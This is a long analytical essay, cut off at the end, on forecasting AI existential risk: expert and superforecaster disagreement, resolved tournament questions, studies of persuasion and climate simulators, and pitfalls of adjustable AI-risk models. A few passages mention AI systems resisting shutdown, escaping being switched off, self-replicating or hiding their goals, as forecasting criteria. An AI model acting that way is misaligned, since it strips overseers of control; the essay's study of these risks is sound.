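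Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued about this conclusion. One pointed out that the conclusion describes a general difference in worldview only if the worried group also trusts long arguments on other subjects. If the group trusts them only about AI, the reader said, this could be special pleading for an idea its members are attached to. Another reader suggested, more charitably, that anyone who predicts something unprecedented needs several steps to explain why the future will differ from the past, whereas a sceptic can point to the historical record.

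The first reader accepted this but didn't think it helped. He replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument that hasn't persuaded smart people with good forecasting records is probably no exception. He also thought the worried group had more reason to be biased, since its members would be among the most important people in history if they were right. He would have read the result differently if the superforecasters had all raised their estimates to 1% or 2%.

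His argument about long chains is a good one, but it also applies to the sceptics. Several of them got their low estimates by multiplying the probabilities of many steps, which is also a long argument about an unprecedented future. Those estimates depend on having found the right steps and on there being no other route to disaster. The rest of his case depends on how accurate superforecasters have been about AI, and the tournament's results now provide some evidence on that.

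### How far to trust the conditional forecasts

The study relies on people's guesses about how they would react to future events, and there are signs that those guesses were unreliable. One question asked about "escalating warning shots", in which AI causes a disaster that kills at least 10,000 people or does at least $1 billion of damage, followed within three years by one about ten times as bad. Worried participants' median forecast of existential catastrophe if this happened was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. The second figure is lower than their forecast without any disasters. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

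Worried participants also mispredicted how politics would affect their forecasts. As a group, they had expected policies such as mandatory testing to make little difference, but within weeks three of them had lowered their forecasts because politicians and the public were taking the subject more seriously. A calculation of how much participants will converge in 2030 deserves little confidence if they can't predict what will change their forecasts a month from now.

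Participants may also give different conditional forecasts because they interpret a question differently, even though they might react identically to any actual event. If the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried participant may imagine a system fighting off a government, while a sceptic may imagine a harmless glitch that technically meets the definition. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement was confused by several definitions in the dangerous-abilities question. He thought one requirement was far harder than the rest for frontier models, which need specialised hardware, and that humans would need a team of engineers to meet it.

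The organisers picked people because they disagreed, so the study also can't show how far apart experts and forecasters are in general. With 11 people on each side, one person's answer can change a ranking, and most cruxes were not reliably better than others once the researchers allowed for chance. The worried participants came largely through the funder's network, and the funder's researchers would judge whether AI had caused a catastrophe. Neither fact explains why the two sides failed to converge, but worried people recruited elsewhere might have named different cruxes.

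### What has happened since

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI, but the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
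|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts had given each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. This weakens the claim that the superforecasters' lack of movement is a strong signal, since their record is worst on AI. But it doesn't show that the experts are better judges of existential risk. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumes nothing will change, or one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation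 between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risks.

A sceptic can consistently admit being wrong about the benchmarks without raising her forecast of catastrophe, because the sceptics said in 2023, before most of these results were in, that many advances in AI's abilities wouldn't change their forecasts much. One question asked whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving one of several famous mathematical problems, including the Millennium Prize problems. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the worried group gave it 10%. By the participants' own conditional forecasts, a yes would put the median forecast of catastrophe at 0.12% among sceptics and 20% among the worried group, almost exactly where they finished in 2023.

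Superforecasters no longer seem to expect slower AI progress than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Both groups thought that AI would be able to complete tasks of about three and a half hours at that reliability at the end of 2026, whereas METR's figures from November imply roughly seven hours. These experts are a different group from the worried participants of 2023, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that disagreement about the speed of AI progress can shrink or even reverse, and that the disagreement about extinction has other causes.

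The question about dangerous abilities, the best crux of 2023, doesn't close until 31 December 2030. It resolves yes only if METR or a similar evaluator concludes that the best models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and escape being switched off, in the real world or in tests that closely resemble it. If evaluators disagree, a panel will decide what most of them believe. AI systems can now work alone for much longer than in 2023, which bears on all three abilities, but a long time horizon on software tasks is not enough for a yes. A model that could do the first two but not the third would alarm many people, and the answer would still be no. The worried participants might then not become less worried, although they forecast in 2023 that they would.

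### An agreement without numbers

A later attempt at common ground, which didn't ask for probabilities, concerned two widely read accounts of AI's future published in April 2025, *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argued that AI would change the economy gradually, as earlier technologies had. In their newsletter of the same name, they wrote about why a middle ground between the accounts was hard to find, and about how hard it is to understand one worldview while committed to another.

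That November, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues including Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), set out what both sides could accept. The two sides' dispute resembles the one in the 2023 study. One side expected AI to transform the world within a decade, with progress accelerating once AI automates AI research, while the other expected year-on-year improvement.

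They agreed on more than that contrast suggests. Both sides expected AI to have an economic impact at least comparable to the internet's, but thought it might still fail at routine real-world tasks through 2029. Both thought nobody had solved alignment, so training models well could not be the only safeguard. Kapoor and his co-authors therefore wanted to stop AI from controlling critical systems on its own. They also wanted developers to be open about their work, independent auditors to check it, and governments to become better able to track what companies were doing. Both sides opposed letting AI improve itself unmonitored and wanted its useful applications to spread.

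The statement did not resolve the original dispute about speed. It is also weak evidence of convergence, because the two sides could choose to include only points they already agreed on. But it names policies that both sides think would help, which the 2023 conditional forecasts could not do.

The 2023 sceptics might well have signed it. Gus said "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should get the same policy response as a 25% chance. For people who think like that, a 167-fold disagreement about the probability of catastrophe may make very little difference to what governments should do now.

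## Is there evidence that using such a model changes minds?

There is no direct evidence either way, because nobody appears to have published a controlled study of an AI risk or takeoff playground. The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts while revising its own model, and the opponents of 2023 hardly changed their views, but neither case shows whether a playground changes an ordinary visitor's mind. The closest evidence comes from studies of people who heard arguments about AI risk, used climate simulators or did research with their opponents.

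### Hearing the case for AI risk

Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026 for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares, who had given the highest total risk estimate of any of Carlsmith's reviewers, spent about 13 minutes arguing that advanced AI could drive humanity extinct. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same questions anonymously before and after the event.

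For the main question, people chose one of seven ranges for the likelihood that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Using the midpoint of each range, the average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 raised theirs and six lowered it. The table leaves out one person who had never heard the arguments before.

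| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who knew the subject changed their estimates less, presumably because they had already taken the arguments into account. Most people who open an AI risk playground probably know the arguments too, so the small changes in the lower half of the table are likely to predict their responses better than the large ones at the top. The two experts who lowered their estimates are too few to show a trend.

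The study had no comparison group, and the speaker was one of its two authors. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and could easily guess which way he hoped to move them. People also rated their prior familiarity only after the event, so those impressed by the talk may have decided that they hadn't known much before. Confidence also rose, most among newcomers. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people really updated their beliefs, but a persuasive speech would raise confidence whether or not its argument was sound.

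A small randomised experiment found less change in opinion. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, most of them academics. Each read one of four short passages. Three were warnings about the dangers of advanced technology, including one from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

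Participants' answers shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage if they split evenly, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Reading a passage for less than five minutes is also a weak test of whether experts can change their minds.

Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about AI safety. In the whole sample, 63% knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation. Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain some of the scepticism. The causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Unfamiliarity can't explain much about the sceptics of 2023, who spent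 a median of 80 hours on the question.

### When the slider changes the answer

Changes of mind are hard to measure. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports an informal poll of about 570 Americans, run in four rounds. People gave a probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and then gave the probability again. In the main round, 20% raised their answer, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3%.

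People answered by typing a number, moving a slider or pressing a button for a range. Those with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. Those with buttons gave lower probabilities from the start, perhaps because two of the buttons were for values below 5%, which made low answers seem more acceptable. If a before-and-after test of a playground relied on the playground's sliders, it would therefore count some imprecise slider movements as changes of mind.

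The pollsters included a dummy argument, that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People found it more compelling than most of the real arguments, though it did little to raise their estimates. In an early round that listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and only seven raised them. AI Impacts calls the poll small and scrappy, and the answers were often hard to make sense of. One person rated an argument four out of five for persuasiveness but cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. If the public answers this erratically, an average change of a point or two after using a model would be very weak evidence that the model changed minds, unless there was a comparison group.

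Games about AI provide even less evidence. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, in which players act out a race to develop advanced AI, but they relied on facilitators' reflections and didn't test what players believed. One player wrote an essay titled *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* after spending an afternoon as a rogue AI in an exercise based on *AI 2027*. But one enthusiastic account can't show how many other players changed their views, or whether those changes lasted.

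### What climate simulators teach

Climate researchers have much better data. C-ROADS is a public model that calculates how much the planet will warm if countries keep a given set of emissions pledges. In *World Climate*, a role-playing exercise built around it, participants act as delegations to the United Nations climate talks and negotiate a deal. A facilitator enters their pledges into the model, shows them the result and sends them back to negotiate.

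In the organisers' experience, the first round always falls short, often leading to warming of about 3.3°C by 2100. This tends to surprise participants. The facilitator explains that the atmosphere works like a bathtub, in which carbon dioxide keeps rising as long as emissions pour in faster than oceans and plants drain them away, so a small cut in emissions only slows the rise.

*Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) reports surveys of participants before and after 39 sessions in eight countries. The table gives the gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. By convention, 0.3 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

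| What the survey measured | Gain |
|---|---|
| Sense of urgency | 0.38 |
| Understanding of how carbon dioxide builds up | 0.35 |
| Knowledge of the effects of climate change | 0.35 |
| Intention to act | 0.28 |
| Knowledge that people are the cause | 0.27 |
| Hope | 0.20 |

The gain of 0.27 means the share of correct answers about the cause rose from 74% to 85%. People whose sense of urgency grew also became more willing to act, but gains in knowledge were not linked to willingness to act. American participants who opposed government regulation of free markets gained as much as the others, so a model may be able to reach people whose politics incline them against its message.

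These results don't isolate the model's effect, though. The study had no comparison group. Participants also heard a talk about rising seas and failing crops, argued with each other for up to three hours and filled in the second survey soon afterwards. Only 42% of the 2,042 participants gave usable answers. Some of the researchers ran sessions, and several worked for Climate Interactive, the organisation that distributes the model.

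Later studies used En-ROADS, a related simulator in which users adjust policies such as carbon prices and subsidies. Rooney-Varga, Cheney and colleagues (2026) found that decision-makers in government, business and charities knew more about climate solutions after a workshop and felt more able to act. Nearly 1,000 people took part, including members of Congress and mayors, according to Climate Interactive's *New Research* (2026). Rooney-Varga, Coleman and colleagues (2025) studied whether such gains last and lead to action. Climate Interactive's *New Study* (2025) reports that many of the more than 1,200 participants later took action on climate change and credited the simulation. The 2026 study suggests that senior people will engage with a simulator. The 2025 result is harder to interpret, because people are poor judges of what caused their own behaviour. An interview study described by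 the MIT Sloan Sustainability Initiative is even weaker evidence of a typical effect, because it invited only the students whose sense of urgency had grown the most.

### The sliders alone

An online experiment at the University of Hagen, a German distance-learning university, comes closest to testing a playground. Researchers randomly assigned students to four groups and analysed data from 249 of them. Three groups had eight minutes to find En-ROADS settings that would limit warming to 1.5°C, with varying amounts of guidance. The fourth spent eight minutes studying two screenshots, one of the default settings and one of a solution. Comparing the other groups with the fourth therefore separates the effect of using the model from the effect of seeing its answer.

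Using the simulator changed what students thought about particular policies. They rated carbon pricing as more effective than the comparison group did, and renewable subsidies and energy efficiency as less effective. They also felt better able to judge climate policies with the help of such tools. But the groups hardly differed in how serious they thought climate change was, how urgently they thought governments should act, or how much they meant to do about it themselves. They also gave similar ratings to actual proposals from German politicians and a United Nations conference.

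Students can learn how a system behaves without changing their opinion on the disputed question. But the experiment was too small to detect effects below medium size, and the gains from *World Climate* were all smaller than that. It can't rule out that eight minutes with the sliders had a small effect on attitudes.

Some of what students learned may also have been wrong. Students who used the simulator were more likely to pick removing carbon dioxide from the air as the most powerful measure. The researchers thought this was a mistake, since current technology can remove very little. They suspected that students had seen how little each of the other measures achieved and put their hopes in the one they knew least about.

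Longer and more sociable formats can change policy views. A randomised trial at French universities assigned 1,845 students to either a three-hour interactive climate workshop or a comparison group. Support for burdensome policies, such as a tax on beef and a ban on short flights, was seven percentage points higher among those who took the workshop. This is better evidence than a before-and-after survey, but the students had three hours of group discussion, whereas most people who use an interactive model online are alone and can leave at any time. *Narrative visualizations*, a review of ways to present data, warns that people may not explore a simulation at all, or may move its controls at random.

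Sceptics seem to be the hardest to persuade. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* describes a test of 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The best one strengthened beliefs about climate change by 2.3%, and the effects were largely limited to people who weren't already sceptical. This seems to conflict with the *World Climate* result for opponents of regulation, but those people had spent hours in a room with others, and someone can dislike regulation without doubting climate science.

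Unlike the AI models, the climate model C-ROADS also closely matches measurements going back to 1850, so students who learn how it behaves learn something about the climate. Davidson's takeoff model shows users what follows from his assumptions, but critics dispute those assumptions. Users can still learn undisputed things from the AI playgrounds, such as the fact that a chain of six fairly likely steps may be unlikely as a whole.

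Someone could adapt the Hagen experiment to AI risk quite cheaply. Sceptics and worried people would first give their overall probability of catastrophe. A random half would then use an interactive model, while the others read a page with the same default settings and results. A month later, everyone would give a probability again and name the assumption that mattered most to them. Detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 175 people in each half. The question about assumptions matters as much as the probability, because sceptics and worried people who kept their original estimates but named the same assumption would have found something to investigate.

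### Do people bend evidence to fit their views?

A well-known experiment suggests that giving the same evidence to people who disagree can deepen their disagreement. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students, half of them in favour of capital punishment and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and one finding that it didn't. The students thought the study that supported their own view was better done, whichever research method it used, and criticised the other. By their own account, they became more convinced of their original position.

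The psychologists called this one-sided scrutiny "biased assimilation", and users of a model of AI risk can easily fall into it. A sceptic who gets a 0.4% risk may accept the model as it is, while one who gets 20% starts looking for a missing safeguard. Both reactions can be reasonable, since a surprising result is some evidence of a mistake. But the sceptic's version will then keep errors that lower the estimated risk, and her opponent's will keep errors that raise it.

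Later research supports the finding of biased scrutiny more strongly than the finding that views harden. The students in the 1979 study only reported how they thought their attitudes had changed. When Arthur Miller and colleagues (1993) also measured attitudes directly before and after, people still preferred evidence that agreed with them, but their attitudes didn't generally move further apart. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020) ran three large survey experiments, one of them on capital punishment, and found no sign that unwelcome evidence strengthened people's existing views. So a sceptic may well discount a worrying result, but it is unlikely to make her more sceptical.

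Another worry is that people who are good with numbers might use that skill to defend their side. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this with 1,111 American adults, in a study first circulated in 2013. Some of them saw these results from an imaginary trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Didn't use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

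Participants saw the counts but not the last column. Many people notice that 223 is the largest number and conclude that the cream works, although patients did better without it. People with better numerical skills were more likely to get this right. Other participants saw the same counts presented as the effect of handgun bans on crime. There, the numerically skilled did much better when the correct answer suited their politics than when it didn't, and this gap was wider for them than for people with weaker numerical skills.

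Evidence is mixed on whether numerical skill makes the bias worse, an idea Kahan and colleagues called "motivated numeracy". Matthew Nurse and Will Grant (2020) found a similar pattern with data about climate change, but Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand did not in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample* (2023). This evidence doesn't establish that forecasters and modellers are especially prone to fooling themselves, but their skill may not protect them. That is a good reason to choose settings before looking at the output, as Kokotajlo tried to do.

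### Working with an opponent

Scientists who run a study together with their opponents have to agree on a fair test before they know the result, which makes it harder for them to criticize the test afterwards. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 people who had worked on 18 such projects, mostly in psychology and related fields, and 29 people from 13 projects replied. About 34% of them reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

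The survey asked whether *either* side had shifted, so the 34% isn't the share of scientists who changed their own minds. Those who reported a change said either that both sides had moved about equally or that their opponent had moved towards them. Five complained that their opponent hadn't moved far enough. Nobody said that the results had favoured the other side.

Isch and colleagues consider two possible explanations. The losers may have been less likely to answer the survey, or each side may have interpreted the same data as a victory. Nobody who had abandoned a collaboration answered the survey, and it relied on people's memories of their earlier beliefs. The 2023 project on AI risk avoided relying on memory by recording everyone's forecasts at the start and the end.

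The "complicated" answers are the most interesting for AI risk. Several scientists said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. One wrote that people don't change their minds much and "just open them a little wider". Psychologists can make this kind of progress because their rival theories can each be true of different people or situations. Opponents on AI risk could make similar progress on conditional questions, for instance by agreeing that the danger is high if AI systems can hide their goals and low if they can't. But they also disagree about whether the catastrophe will happen, and that question has only one answer.

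Most of the scientists found the work harder than an ordinary project, and most thought the result was better. All but two said they would do it again, nine of them with reservations. They recommended writing down predictions in advance and bringing in a neutral arbiter whom both sides trusted. A public web page with sliders includes neither step unless somebody organises people around it.

### Did a model settle the fight over California's oil platforms?

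Martin and colleagues' best example of a model that ended a dispute concerns oil platforms off southern California. They say 20 of 22 organisations came to back the same plan. The main facts are on the public record. Max Henrion, Brock Bernstein and Surya Swamy described the model in a 2015 paper, *A Multi-Attribute Decision Analysis for Decommissioning Offshore Oil and Gas Platforms*. The model compared removing the 27 platforms completely with cutting off the tops and leaving the rest as artificial reefs. Users could choose how much weight to give factors such as cost, fish, air pollution and strict compliance with the original leases. California passed its law in 2010.

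The claim that the model produced the agreement is harder to confirm. It comes from people with a stake in the method, since Henrion founded Lumina, the company that sells Analytica, and Chrisman, one of Martin's co-authors, is Lumina's chief technology officer. Martin and colleagues don't say what the 22 organisations thought beforehand, how anyone counted their support or why two didn't give it.

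The 2010 law may also have had other causes. California's legislature passed a similar bill in 2001, years before the model existed, but Governor Gray Davis vetoed it because he thought the environmental benefits were unproven. The 2010 law gave the state a large share of the money that oil companies would save by leaving part of a platform in place, and California was badly short of money at the time. The model's estimates of the savings and the effects on fish may well have helped, but legislators had reasons to pass the law without them.

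The law didn't end the argument either. It lets companies apply, case by case, to leave part of a platform standing, but doesn't require them to. Most of the platforms are in federal waters, where the federal government also has to agree. In the ten years after the law passed, no company used it to turn a platform into a reef. The Environmental Defense Center, a law group in Santa Barbara, kept campaigning for complete removal.

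Even if the modellers' account is right, their problem was much easier than AI risk. The organisations had a decision to make and known options. Engineers could also estimate the cost of removing a platform, and divers had spent years counting the fish around the platforms. Because there were savings to share, the organisations could support the same plan for different reasons. An oil company could support it to save money and an angler could support it to keep the fish, without either having to persuade the other.

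A model of AI risk could help in the same way if it were about a decision. Jones's model is one of the few that are. Suppose a sceptic and a worried expert used the final medians from the 2023 collaboration, 0.12% and 20%, as the risk of deploying a powerful AI. In the nine-line version with the starting values, deployment is worthwhile at any risk below 35%, so both would deploy. With a curvature of 2, the limit falls to 4.9% and only the sceptic would deploy. Whether their 167-fold disagreement about the risk matters for this decision therefore depends on how much they value extra wealth, which they may never have discussed.

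## How can an adjustable model mislead its users?

People can form false beliefs from a model, as some of the Hagen students did about removing carbon dioxide from the air. With models of AI, this can happen before users move a slider.

### Taking the defaults for a forecast

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained that journalists had misread the page for its new model. The page used Lifland's median values by default, and a note in the top left corner identified them as his, but the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror presented the result as Kokotajlo's view. The group then changed the defaults to Kokotajlo's.

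The same four newspapers also compared two different kinds of number. The 2027 in *AI 2027* was a mode, the single year that Kokotajlo and colleagues thought most likely, as they explained in a note added to the scenario in November 2025. The new figure came from running the model with every parameter at its median. Forecasts of AI usually have a long tail of late dates, so the mode comes earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and smaller chances in each later year. Her mode is 2027 and her median is 2030. Anyone who compared her old mode with her new median would report a three-year delay, even if she hadn't changed her forecast.

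The newspapers were right that Kokotajlo now expected AGI later, but their comparison couldn't show how much later.

Running a model once with every parameter at its median doesn't generally give the same result as the median of a Monte Carlo simulation. In the nine-cell table that illustrated Bates's method, setting both premises to their middle value gives 25%, while the median of the nine results is 9%.

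Default results can also depend on conditions that the page doesn't show. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters hadn't agreed on whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Their supplementary materials implied that the dates did, but some forecasters had assumed the opposite. Lifland and colleagues then decided that all their forecasts would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. A reader who quotes one of these dates without that condition wrongly implies that the forecasters expect nobody to intervene.

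The best defence of defaults is that a page has to open with some numbers, and this one said whose they were. Replacing Lifland's values with Kokotajlo's corrects one misreading, but the page still gives one person's settings more prominence than anyone else's. Showing several people's ranges together would be better. Lifland and colleagues did this in their August post, which gave three all-things-considered forecasts for the automation of coding:

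| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

### Entering numbers you don't believe

A critic who thinks a model leaves out an important danger can make it show her total risk estimate only by entering numbers she doesn't believe. Suppose she uses the toy model of catastrophe to put the risk from runaway AI at 80% × 50% × 5%, or 2%. She also thinks there is a 10% chance that a small group will use obedient AI systems to seize power permanently. If the two dangers are independent, her total is 1 − 0.98 × 0.90, or 11.8%.

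The toy model has no slider for the second danger. To make it show 11.8%, she could raise her 5% for "people fail to stop it" to about 30%. The total would then be right, but the model would give bad advice. Suppose she wants to know how much it would help if alignment research halved the chance that an AI system goes astray:

| | Risk now | Risk after the research |
|---|---|---|
| What she believes | 11.8% | 10.9% |
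| What the model shows | 11.8% | 5.9% |

The model overstates the research's benefit more than sixfold because it treats all of the user's worry as worry about runaway AI. The research might even increase the danger of a group seizing power, since such a group would want AI systems that reliably follow orders.

The fellows who tried the Analytica model complained about missing routes to disaster, and simulations of takeoff have a similar problem. In the AI Futures Model, once AI can do all AI research, it becomes better than top experts at nearly everything, mostly through more of the same kind of progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people who expect superintelligence to take a long time usually dispute that step, because they think AI will need data from fields outside AI research, which may be slow to collect. Tadepalli finds such a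 delay plausible but hasn't studied the question enough to take a side.

A critic who holds this view could get a later date by slowing down AI research in the model, but the date would then depend on the wrong evidence. When METR reported that Anthropic's research had sped up, the critic would have to move the date earlier, even though he thinks the report has no bearing on the step he doubts.

The AI Futures Project calls its own model's translation of research ability into general ability very rough. Lifland, one of the modellers, thinks the resulting takeoff is too slow because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy.

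Halstead dealt with the missing automation by changing the simulated results. For each run, he randomly chose whether to cap the time between automated coding and AI that outdoes top experts at two, five or ten years, or to leave it uncapped. In a quarter of the runs he also set a minimum of six months, to allow for delays that an idealised model might miss. Visitors who only have sliders can't make changes like these.

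In the modellers' defence, a model that included every suggested mechanism would be unreadable. A clear structure also makes it easier to say what is missing. Tadepalli could identify the disputed step because the model treats it as a separate stage. One extra slider for "all other routes to catastrophe" would let the critic of the toy model get both the right total and the right benefit from alignment research. It wouldn't explain those other routes, but she would no longer have to misstate her views about runaway AI.

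### Counting the steps

The number of steps in a model can also affect its answer. Kokotajlo and Soares thought Carlsmith's overall estimate was too low because he had multiplied many probabilities together.

Suppose a catastrophe has a true probability of 50% and requires eight steps, each equally likely given the ones before it. Each step must have a probability of about 91.7%, because 0.917⁸ is about 0.5. A user who avoids numbers close to 100% enters 85% for each step. She is wrong by less than seven percentage points every time, but her overall estimate is 0.85⁸, or 27%. If the modeller splits the same story into 16 equally likely steps, the correct answer for each is about 95.8%. A user who enters 90% is closer to the truth on every step, but her overall estimate is only 19%.

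Listing many routes to disaster can inflate a user's estimate. If ten independent routes each have a 1% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. A user who enters 3% for each, thinking that is suitably small, gets 26%. Two routes may also describe the same event, in which case the model counts it twice.

Users can check for this problem by estimating the chance of survival separately. Suppose someone thinks catastrophe requires six steps, each with a 60% chance, which gives 4.7%. Asked about survival, she says it requires four safeguards, each with a 70% chance of holding, which gives 24%. Each set of numbers looks moderate, but humanity either suffers a catastrophe or doesn't, so the two totals should add up to 100%. Hers add up to 29%, so she has to change some of the numbers or admit that one of the lists is wrong. The exercise would be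 useful for the opponents of 2023, since many sceptics multiplied steps to extinction while many worried participants multiplied requirements for survival.

Splitting an argument into steps can also correct mistakes, because someone who gives a single overall probability may forget a necessary step or overlook a route to disaster. The bias may also be modest when there are only a few steps. In Bates's survey, the average overall estimate was only about a quarter higher than the product of the average answers to the six premises. A gap of that size matters, but it can't explain why one side's forecast is 167 times the other's.

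### Reaching the answer you want

A model with many adjustable numbers gives users many ways to reach a conclusion they already favour. Even the three in the simplified coding-uplift method can be enough. The middle row below has Kokotajlo's numbers, and the other two are invented:

| | Speed-up today | Doubling time | Speed-up needed | Coding fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects it soon | 3 times | 4 months | 16 times | August 2027 |
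| Kokotajlo | 2 times | 5 months | 20 times | May 2028 |
| Expects it later | 1.5 times | 8 months | 32 times | August 2030 |

The dates in the top and bottom rows are three years apart because each user leaned the same way on every question, though none of the numbers is absurd. The full AI Futures Model has far more settings, so users have more chances to do this. They don't have to be dishonest, since the experiments on biased assimilation suggest that people check unwelcome results harder than welcome ones.

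Modellers can also set the output aside. In December 2025 Lifland published both the results of the simulation with his own settings and the forecast he actually believed:

| | Model with Lifland's settings | Lifland's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median date for automated coding | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| 90% chance of automated coding by | 2062 | 2085 |
| Superintelligence within one year of automated coding | 26% | 30% |
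| Superintelligence within three years of automated coding | 43% | 60% |

Lifland moved automated coding later because he suspected that the model contained undiscovered mistakes and because AI developers might run short of data. He made takeoff faster partly because the model leaves out the automation of hardware and the economy, and partly because companies with a huge supply of AI labour could switch to research that needs less computing power. The model's settings don't include these adjustments, so a visitor who copies all of Lifland's settings will not get his forecast.

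Lifland's best reply is that critics can examine an adjustment when he publishes its size and his reasons. For example, his concern about undiscovered mistakes led him to forecast a superhuman coder in 2030 when he wrote in April 2025, although one method gave December 2028. In December 2025 he wrote that 2030 now looked more accurate, and he repeated this in August 2026. But if his November forecast of fully automated AI research in 2027 is right, the original model's December 2028 was closer than his adjusted date. Readers can see this because he published both dates.

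Other adjustments are harder for critics to assess. In August 2026 the model with Halstead's settings gave a 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He cut these to 60% and 80%, mainly because the originals felt too confident. In December 2025 Kokotajlo mentioned private information that pointed towards somewhat earlier dates. Readers can see Halstead's numbers, but they have no argument to evaluate when his main reason is a feeling. They can't check Kokotajlo's information at all.

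A flexible model can still fail a test if its makers choose the settings before the evidence arrives. With Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive of the three sets, the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues then calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by at least that much. They acknowledged that the model had been wrong and began looking for the cause.

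The new forecast used several simple extrapolations and a filtered version of the model, which kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. The filtered runs gave a median of February 2027 for AI able to replace every researcher. The median was later when the runs also had to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. Filtering is a reasonable way to use new evidence, but the remaining runs may fit for the wrong reasons. For example, in the median run that matched the November figure, AI was already as good as a typical researcher at choosing experiments in September 2026, which may be false.

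Published settings also help people learn from a forecast that fails. Cotra's 2020 report, usually called *Bio Anchors*, gave 2050 as its median date for AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post, compares the inputs that Cotra and Davidson used with later data. Both were close on how much companies would spend and how much computation a dollar would buy. Their big mistake was assuming that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, when the actual rate was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year makes algorithms about four times as efficient, while 200% a year makes them 243 times as efficient. Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research" on this input. Readers could trace the error to it because she had published her inputs along with the date.

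### Should the inputs be probabilities at all?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that none of them works for human extinction by AI.

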